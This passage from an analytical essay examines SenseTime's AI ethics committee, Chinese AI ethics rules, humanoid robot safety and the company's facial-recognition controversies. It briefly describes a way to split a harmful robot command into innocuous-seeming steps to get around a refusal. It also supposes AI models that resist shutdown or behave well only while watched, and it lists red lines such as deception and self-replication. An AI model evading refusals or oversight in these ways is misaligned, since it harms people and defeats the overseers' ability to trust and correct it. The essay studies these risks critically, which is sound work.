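Insurance could compensate an injured person while the companies argue about fault. But an insurer needs to know how often injuries happen, and the example above shows how uncertain that would be. Suppose a home robot works near people for 1,000 hours a year and a serious injury costs RMB 1 million. At one injury per million hours, the expected cost is RMB 1,000 a year. At one per 10,000 hours, it is RMB 100,000. The clean warehouse record is compatible with both injury rates, so an insurer would have to charge a high premium, exclude close contact from the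 policy, or wait for better data. If an insurer that had seen the logs were willing to offer affordable cover, that would be a useful outside check on a company's claims.

### Governing alongside development

The Boao panel on humanoid robots, where Wang spoke, also discussed how soon governments should regulate. Shen Dou argued for small, rapid steps, with "governance alongside development". He said people should design mechanisms and consider risks, but "we can only start worrying after the technology ...". The Star reported that other Chinese executives on the panel shared his view, but it did not quote Wang on the subject.

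There is a reasonable case for Shen's position, because rules that come too early can demand the impossible, as China's 2023 draft did when it required generated content to be true and accurate. But waiting also causes problems. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) for *新技术总会伴随新风险* that regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and that by the time they can, action is often too late or too expensive. Liang was still fairly optimistic, citing cars as an example. Makers fitted brakes before cars went on sale in large numbers, and engineers were still adding protections such as airbags a century later.

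Robots already have some safeguards. In February 2026 China's industry ministry released its first system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which covers the whole supply chain and includes safety protocols. Shao Hao, chief scientist at the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, told the panel that some protections belong in the hardware. A robot may refuse a direct order to attack someone with a knife, but a user could instead tell it to hold the handle and move quickly to a certain spot. Because each of these instructions looks harmless, Shao wanted emergency stops built in from the outset. These work only if someone sees the danger in time, which may not happen when a robot is unsupervised in a home.

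Two foreign speakers emphasized safeguards more. Sam Daws, an adviser at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited the framework for AI agents that Singapore published in January. Jenny Shipley, who had objected to recording people without proper consent, also asked whom the robots were meant to serve and called for clear ethical frameworks.

Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot company RobotEra, gave the firmest answer on who should decide. He said robots should at most make suggestions and "humans must make the final decisions". According to The Star, the technology executives agreed on this, but the quotation is Chen's. Taken literally, his rule would forbid Level 4, because an unsupervised robot constantly decides where to step and how hard to grip. The rule makes more sense if it covers only larger choices, such as whether a robot may give a patient medicine and which medicine,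 and leaves the robot to decide details such as how to carry the cup.

Wang's long-term goal makes even this version harder to maintain. He told Wang Di that the ideal robot would be a continually evolving agent that plans, acts and reflects by itself, no longer just a tool for fixed tasks. Xiong Youjun, chief executive of the robotics company X-Humanoid, had told the Boao panel that robots should remain tools. As a robot does more planning, it makes more of the larger choices, so a company that wants both autonomy and human decisions will have to specify which choices stay with people.

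### Loss of control

The dangers described so far come from accidents and misuse. Much Western writing is instead about losing control of a capable AI system whose aims people did not intend. Anthropic, an American company, trains its models using *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), under which Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, which matters because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than get round the rules to finish it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, went further in October with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories.

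These concerns call for different evidence from the kind Wang proposes. An emergency stop works on a machine that does nothing to prevent its use, but Microsoft's draft is meant for models that might try to avoid shutdown. Counting safe hours has a similar weakness, because a system that behaved well only while people were watching would build up the same record as a safe one. A small model that moves a gripper around a shop probably has little scope for such behaviour. The concern matters more if general-purpose models direct robots, as Wang now expects, because flaws in those models' aims could then affect what the robots do.

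Wang does not discuss loss of control in his 2026 interviews and reported talks on robots. This is weak evidence about his opinion, because his interviewers mostly asked about products and markets, and a person can take a risk seriously without raising it at a trade conference. SenseTime's ethics principles call for controllable technology, but that is the company's position, which may differ from his.

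The difference in emphasis has more to do with people's work than with their nationality. Corso's worries about stoves, pills and privacy are close to Wang's, and both men come from computer vision. Researchers in China have discussed extreme risks for years. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen Qiusha that companies were rushing into large models while few people discussed how to prevent the risks. He doubted that six months would be enough and thought that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. He also said that AI may assist human decisions but cannot replace them, because it cannot bear responsibility. Chen said something similar at Boao three years later.

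The Fudan researchers also look beyond accidents, asking whether people could keep overall control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They propose that such a system should suspend any action that conflicts with human values until people have deliberated and decided. They also describe a risk framework from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, that lists loss of control alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. They think methods that identify and measure risks in advance work for ordinary AI but would fail for superintelligence, because its behaviour would be too hard to predict. The same objection would apply to a count of safe hours.

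The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has proposed a principle that resembles Shen Dou's but is more demanding. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Yang, Lu and colleagues plot capability against safety and argue that progress should stay near the 45-degree line, where both improve at the same rate. They think safety has fallen far behind, partly because developers add protections only after building a model and finding its weaknesses. Their "red lines" include power-seeking, deception, and AI that copies or improves itself without human direction. They took these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They would also set "yellow lines" below the red lines, as early warnings that trigger stricter testing before a system becomes dangerous.

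Yang and colleagues also argue that world models can help prevent such harms, because a system that can predict the wider effects of its actions can make more responsible decisions. Wang values this ability because it helps a robot complete its task. Prediction improves safety only if the system also gives weight to the harm it predicts, and a world model alone does not ensure that.

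## SenseTime's ethics committee, principles and record

SenseTime's AI Ethics and Governance Committee is responsible for deciding which harms matter and stopping products that would cause them. The company has published principles, white papers and yearly reports on this work.

### The three principles

SenseTime wants its AI to be human-centric, controllable and sustainable, and it defines all three terms in English in SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024*.

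The human-centric principle commits the company to protect human rights and privacy and to "deploy technology without prejudice". On a plain reading, this rules out a camera system that flags people because of their ethnicity. But the principle also calls for balancing historical, cultural and social differences between countries. A manager could cite that clause to defend a product that one government wants and others condemn.

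Controllable technology means that people develop AI, control it and take responsibility for what it does. Control here means being able to stop or correct a system. The principle would forbid a robot that its operator cannot stop, or an automated decision that nobody takes responsibility for. However, it does not limit how the people in control use a system. A police force that can switch off its face-search system and accepts responsibility for it meets the principle whatever it does with the results.

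Sustainability covers society, the economy, culture and the environment, along with openness and inclusive innovation. A product that wastes energy or excludes poorer users would rate worse under this definition, but the definition gives reviewers no threshold to apply.

SenseTime's handbook *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025) traces these ideas to 2017, when the company put them on its website. SenseTime published its fuller Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development in 2020, and the United Nations listed the code in a guide to AI strategies in June 2021. An early company page, *Ethical and Responsible AI*, has the same three principles but puts sustainability first, whereas the newest documents put people first.

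In September 2022 the committee published a white paper, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书*, on what it calls "balanced development", meaning that governance should help the AI industry grow as well as restrain it. That year SenseTime also called for AI to be verifiable (可评估, literally "assessable"). This is a demanding standard, because a claim of good conduct is verifiable only if someone outside the company can check it. A 2023 white paper applied the principles to the risks of developing and using large models.

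SenseTime also ranks its goals in four steps. A usable system does its job, and a reliable one is also safe and robust where it operates. A controllable system protects people's rights and their power over it, and a trustworthy one conforms to human values. The company's seven design rules are more practical. Under them, developers should collect only the personal information they need, inform users of a product's limits and risks, and keep records that link an output to the model and data behind it.

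### The committee and Wang's place

SenseTime founded its ethics committee in January 2020, according to its *AI Ethics and Governance*. Internal members are senior leaders from related departments. External members come from universities, technology companies or think tanks, and either the board of directors or at least two internal members must nominate them. The company's page does not name any members, so readers cannot check whether the external ones have business ties to SenseTime.

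The chair is Zhang Wang (张望), a SenseTime vice-president who held the post in 2023 and signed the foreword to the December 2025 handbook. A secretariat does the daily work, and working groups handle ethics review, information security, standards and other tasks.

Wang Xiaogang has no known role on the committee. The handbook does not mention him, and SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* does not list him on any of the board's four committees. He does have a general responsibility as an executive director. The board and all directors declare in SenseTime's newest sustainability report, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), that it contains no false or misleading statements and no major omissions.

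It is unclear whether the committee reviews the robots Wang now develops. ACE Robotics is a separate company with other investors, and SenseTime says its review process covers the group's own products.

### One product's path through review

Suppose that a SenseTime team wants to sell software that searches a city's camera footage for a person who fits a description. The example is an illustration, since neither the handbook nor the newest report follows a real product through review. The result depends mainly on the product's risk rating, for which SenseTime gives these definitions:

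| Rating | What it covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Products without machine learning or AI functions | No ethics review |
| E1 | No obvious effect on safety, personal rights, fair markets, public security or the environment | Mainly self-checks |
| E2 | An indirect or potentially important effect on any of these | Special assessment |
| E3 | A direct effect on any of these | Strict review throughout |
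| E4 | Products that break the law or SenseTime's principles | Complete ban |

The team opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a self-assessment of the design. Ethics staff then assign the rating. The search software would probably be rated E3, because it directly affects personal rights and public security. If it let the user filter people by ethnicity, it should be rated E4, and the team would have to redesign or abandon it.

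Before release, the team answers a second checklist about development. Ethics staff either approve the product or send it back for changes and another review. After release, they follow up on every E3 product and some E2 products by examining documents and surveying customers and users. SenseTime says in the handbook that it can reject a proposal, halt development or withdraw a product already in use.

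Those are substantial powers, but the process has weak points. The rating depends on what the product team discloses, and a team could describe an ethnicity filter as "attribute search". The published flowchart shows only business staff and ethics staff, and no committee vote. The chair and members approve major decisions and policies, but SenseTime does not explain which products reach them or what happens when a senior executive disputes a refusal. Follow-up also relies on the buyer. A police department can answer a survey about the search software, but the people it films are not customers and may not know the software exists.

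The ethics chapters of SenseTime's two most recent sustainability reports do not give the number of products reviewed, changed or refused, which would show how often ethics staff use these powers. They do give the number of AI ethics standards that SenseTime has helped to write. That total rose from 34 at the end of 2024 to more than 80 a year later, a jump large enough to suggest that the method of counting changed. Yet the company does publish some less flattering figures, such as the one corruption-related lawsuit it disclosed in the 2024 report.

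SenseTime says a third party audited its governance system, review platform, individual review projects and review standards in 2024, but the report doesn't name the auditor or give its findings. In January 2025 the committee earned certification under a pilot scheme run by China's science ministry and market regulator. Certification of a management system is evidence that the company has procedures and staff, but weaker evidence that they make the right decisions. SenseTime aims to publish a report on its ethics reviews in 2026 or 2027, which would be much more useful if it included figures for refusals.

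### SenseTrust and trustworthy large models

SenseTime's ethics staff consider whether the company should sell a product. SenseTrust, a set of tools the company launched in July 2023, tests whether the product works as its developers intend. The tools cover data processing, training, deployment and use. They remove personal details from data and check it for bias and for samples planted by attackers. They also test whether slightly altered inputs can fool a model, and help developers strengthen it. In applications, they detect forged images and add digital watermarks that identify generated content.

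A harmful product could pass all these tests. If the face-search software used lawfully collected data, resisted attack and recognised every ethnic group equally well, it would score highly for security and fairness, but its accuracy would also make it more effective at singling out one group. SenseTrust also does not guarantee that a chatbot's answers are true. The University of Hong Kong gave SenseTime poor hallucination scores two years after the company released the tools.

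In December 2023 SenseTime and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, produced a report on trustworthy large models. They recommend managing risk in the software framework, the training data, the model itself and the content it generates. This is sensible because a fault in one place can make precautions in another ineffective. For example, a well-tested model can still give bad medical advice if its training data was wrong.

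SenseTime admits in the handbook that existing ethics tests do not fully cover the new risks of large models, particularly false information and attacks that make a model misbehave. The company also helps to set the tests. Its committee chair co-leads the AI governance group of China's national AI standards body, and SenseTime heads the national working group on face-recognition standards. Such work needs people with technical knowledge, but it gives the company influence over the criteria others will use to judge its products.

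### From company policy to legal duty

SenseTime set up its committee voluntarily, but Chinese rules now require many companies to have one. Since December 2023, general measures on science and technology ethics have required committees at organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. Ten government departments have since issued trial measures specifically for AI. These took effect on 2 April 2026, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* by 段志超, 王雨婷, 洪丹敏 and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced them the next day.

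Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation of the final text of the measures. They apply to AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. A company doing such work must have a committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and must ensure that the committee can work independently. If the committee cannot do the job, the company must use an outside service centre.

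A normal review needs at least five members present. The committee has 30 days to approve a project, require changes or refuse it, though it may take longer over complex cases. Applicants have three working days to appeal. The committee must usually review approved projects again within 12 months and can suspend or end them.

These rules regulate some matters that SenseTime could previously decide for itself. Even the simplified procedure for low-risk projects requires two committee members, so self-checks alone would not be enough for an E1 product that falls within the measures. Companies must also register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports. This gives officials information that SenseTime's public reports omit, but the measures do not require companies to publish it.

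Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, whom the authorities appoint. China Electronics News lists them as follows:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer opinion;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The last category matters most for Wang's work because it appears to cover household robots that act without supervision, as well as Level 4 cars. If the authorities agree, Wang's plan to prove robots in business settings before they enter homes will not be enough. The developer's committee would also have to approve the project, and an expert panel would check that decision. The committee would then review the project about every six months.

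A public chatbot may fit the category on public opinion. However, a project does not need review by the expert panel if other rules, such as those on generative AI, already require a filing or licence and ethics is part of that approval.

The final measures differ in several ways from the August 2025 draft, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Privacy is now a separate subject of review, and a service centre may no longer conduct both the first and second reviews of the same project. But the final text is weaker on risk assessment. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final version, in Geopolitechs' translation, refers only to risks from its expected application. For surveillance software,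 this could leave out what a buyer later does with it, which is the most serious danger.

Facial recognition is not on the list for expert review. Search software that suggests matches for a police officer to check is probably not "highly autonomous", so the company's own committee might make the final decision.

The system is still new. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Shanghai, where SenseTime has its mainland headquarters, has one of these zones.

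### Facial recognition and the Entity List

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added SenseTime and 27 other Chinese organisations, including police bodies and other AI companies, to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to those listed. The department said the 28 organisations were implicated in human rights abuses in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime said it was deeply disappointed, that it obeyed the law wherever it operated, and that it was developing a code of ethics.

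The listing was an administrative decision, not a court judgment, and the department did not publish its evidence against each company. In April 2019, before the listing, The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, and named SenseTime among the companies behind such systems. A SenseTime spokeswoman said the relevant teams were not aware of anyone using its technology for profiling. The same month, the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had sold its 51% stake in a Xinjiang policing technology venture founded in 2017.

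A SenseTime patent application described searching images for Uyghurs with features such as sunglasses and a beard. SenseTime told the BBC in January 2021 that the reference was regrettable and that the application came before its code of ethics, which it had begun work on in mid-2019. In December 2021 the US Treasury cited SenseTime's patent applications when it barred Americans from investing in the company. The Treasury also said that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime said the accusations were unfounded and reflected a misperception of the company. It postponed its share sale and listed in Hong Kong on 30 December.

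SenseTime founded the committee three months after the 2019 listing, so the committee could not have prevented the conduct behind it. The Xinjiang venture and its sale also predate the committee. The company's explanation of the patent is less convincing. According to the handbook, SenseTime had already published its human-centric principle in 2017. If that date is right, the company had a standard for judging any later application, though it had not yet written the full code or appointed a committee.

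The committee has been able to deal with older products since 2020, so before the Treasury's decision it had almost two years to examine any software that classified people by ethnicity. SenseTime says that by 2021 it had a system for stopping existing products that broke its principles. The handbook does not say whether anyone used this system on surveillance software. It describes an internal library of more than 100 AI ethics cases from around the world but does not mention Xinjiang or the Entity List.

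The issue remains current because SenseTime still sells the technology. SenseTime says cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Dubai and Singapore use its SenseFoundry platform to analyse footage from city cameras. Such a system can find a lost child or help manage traffic, so a city's use of it is not evidence of ethnic profiling.

Outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whether any current product can sort people by ethnicity, which police contracts the committee has reviewed, or whether it has turned one down. An independent laboratory could check for ethnic sorting by testing the software and examining the list of personal attributes it recognises. Finding out how customers use the software would be harder. SenseTime would need contracts that forbid profiling, access to search records, and the ability to withdraw service. When the customer is a police force, the state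 is both the buyer and the supervisor of the company's ethics committee.
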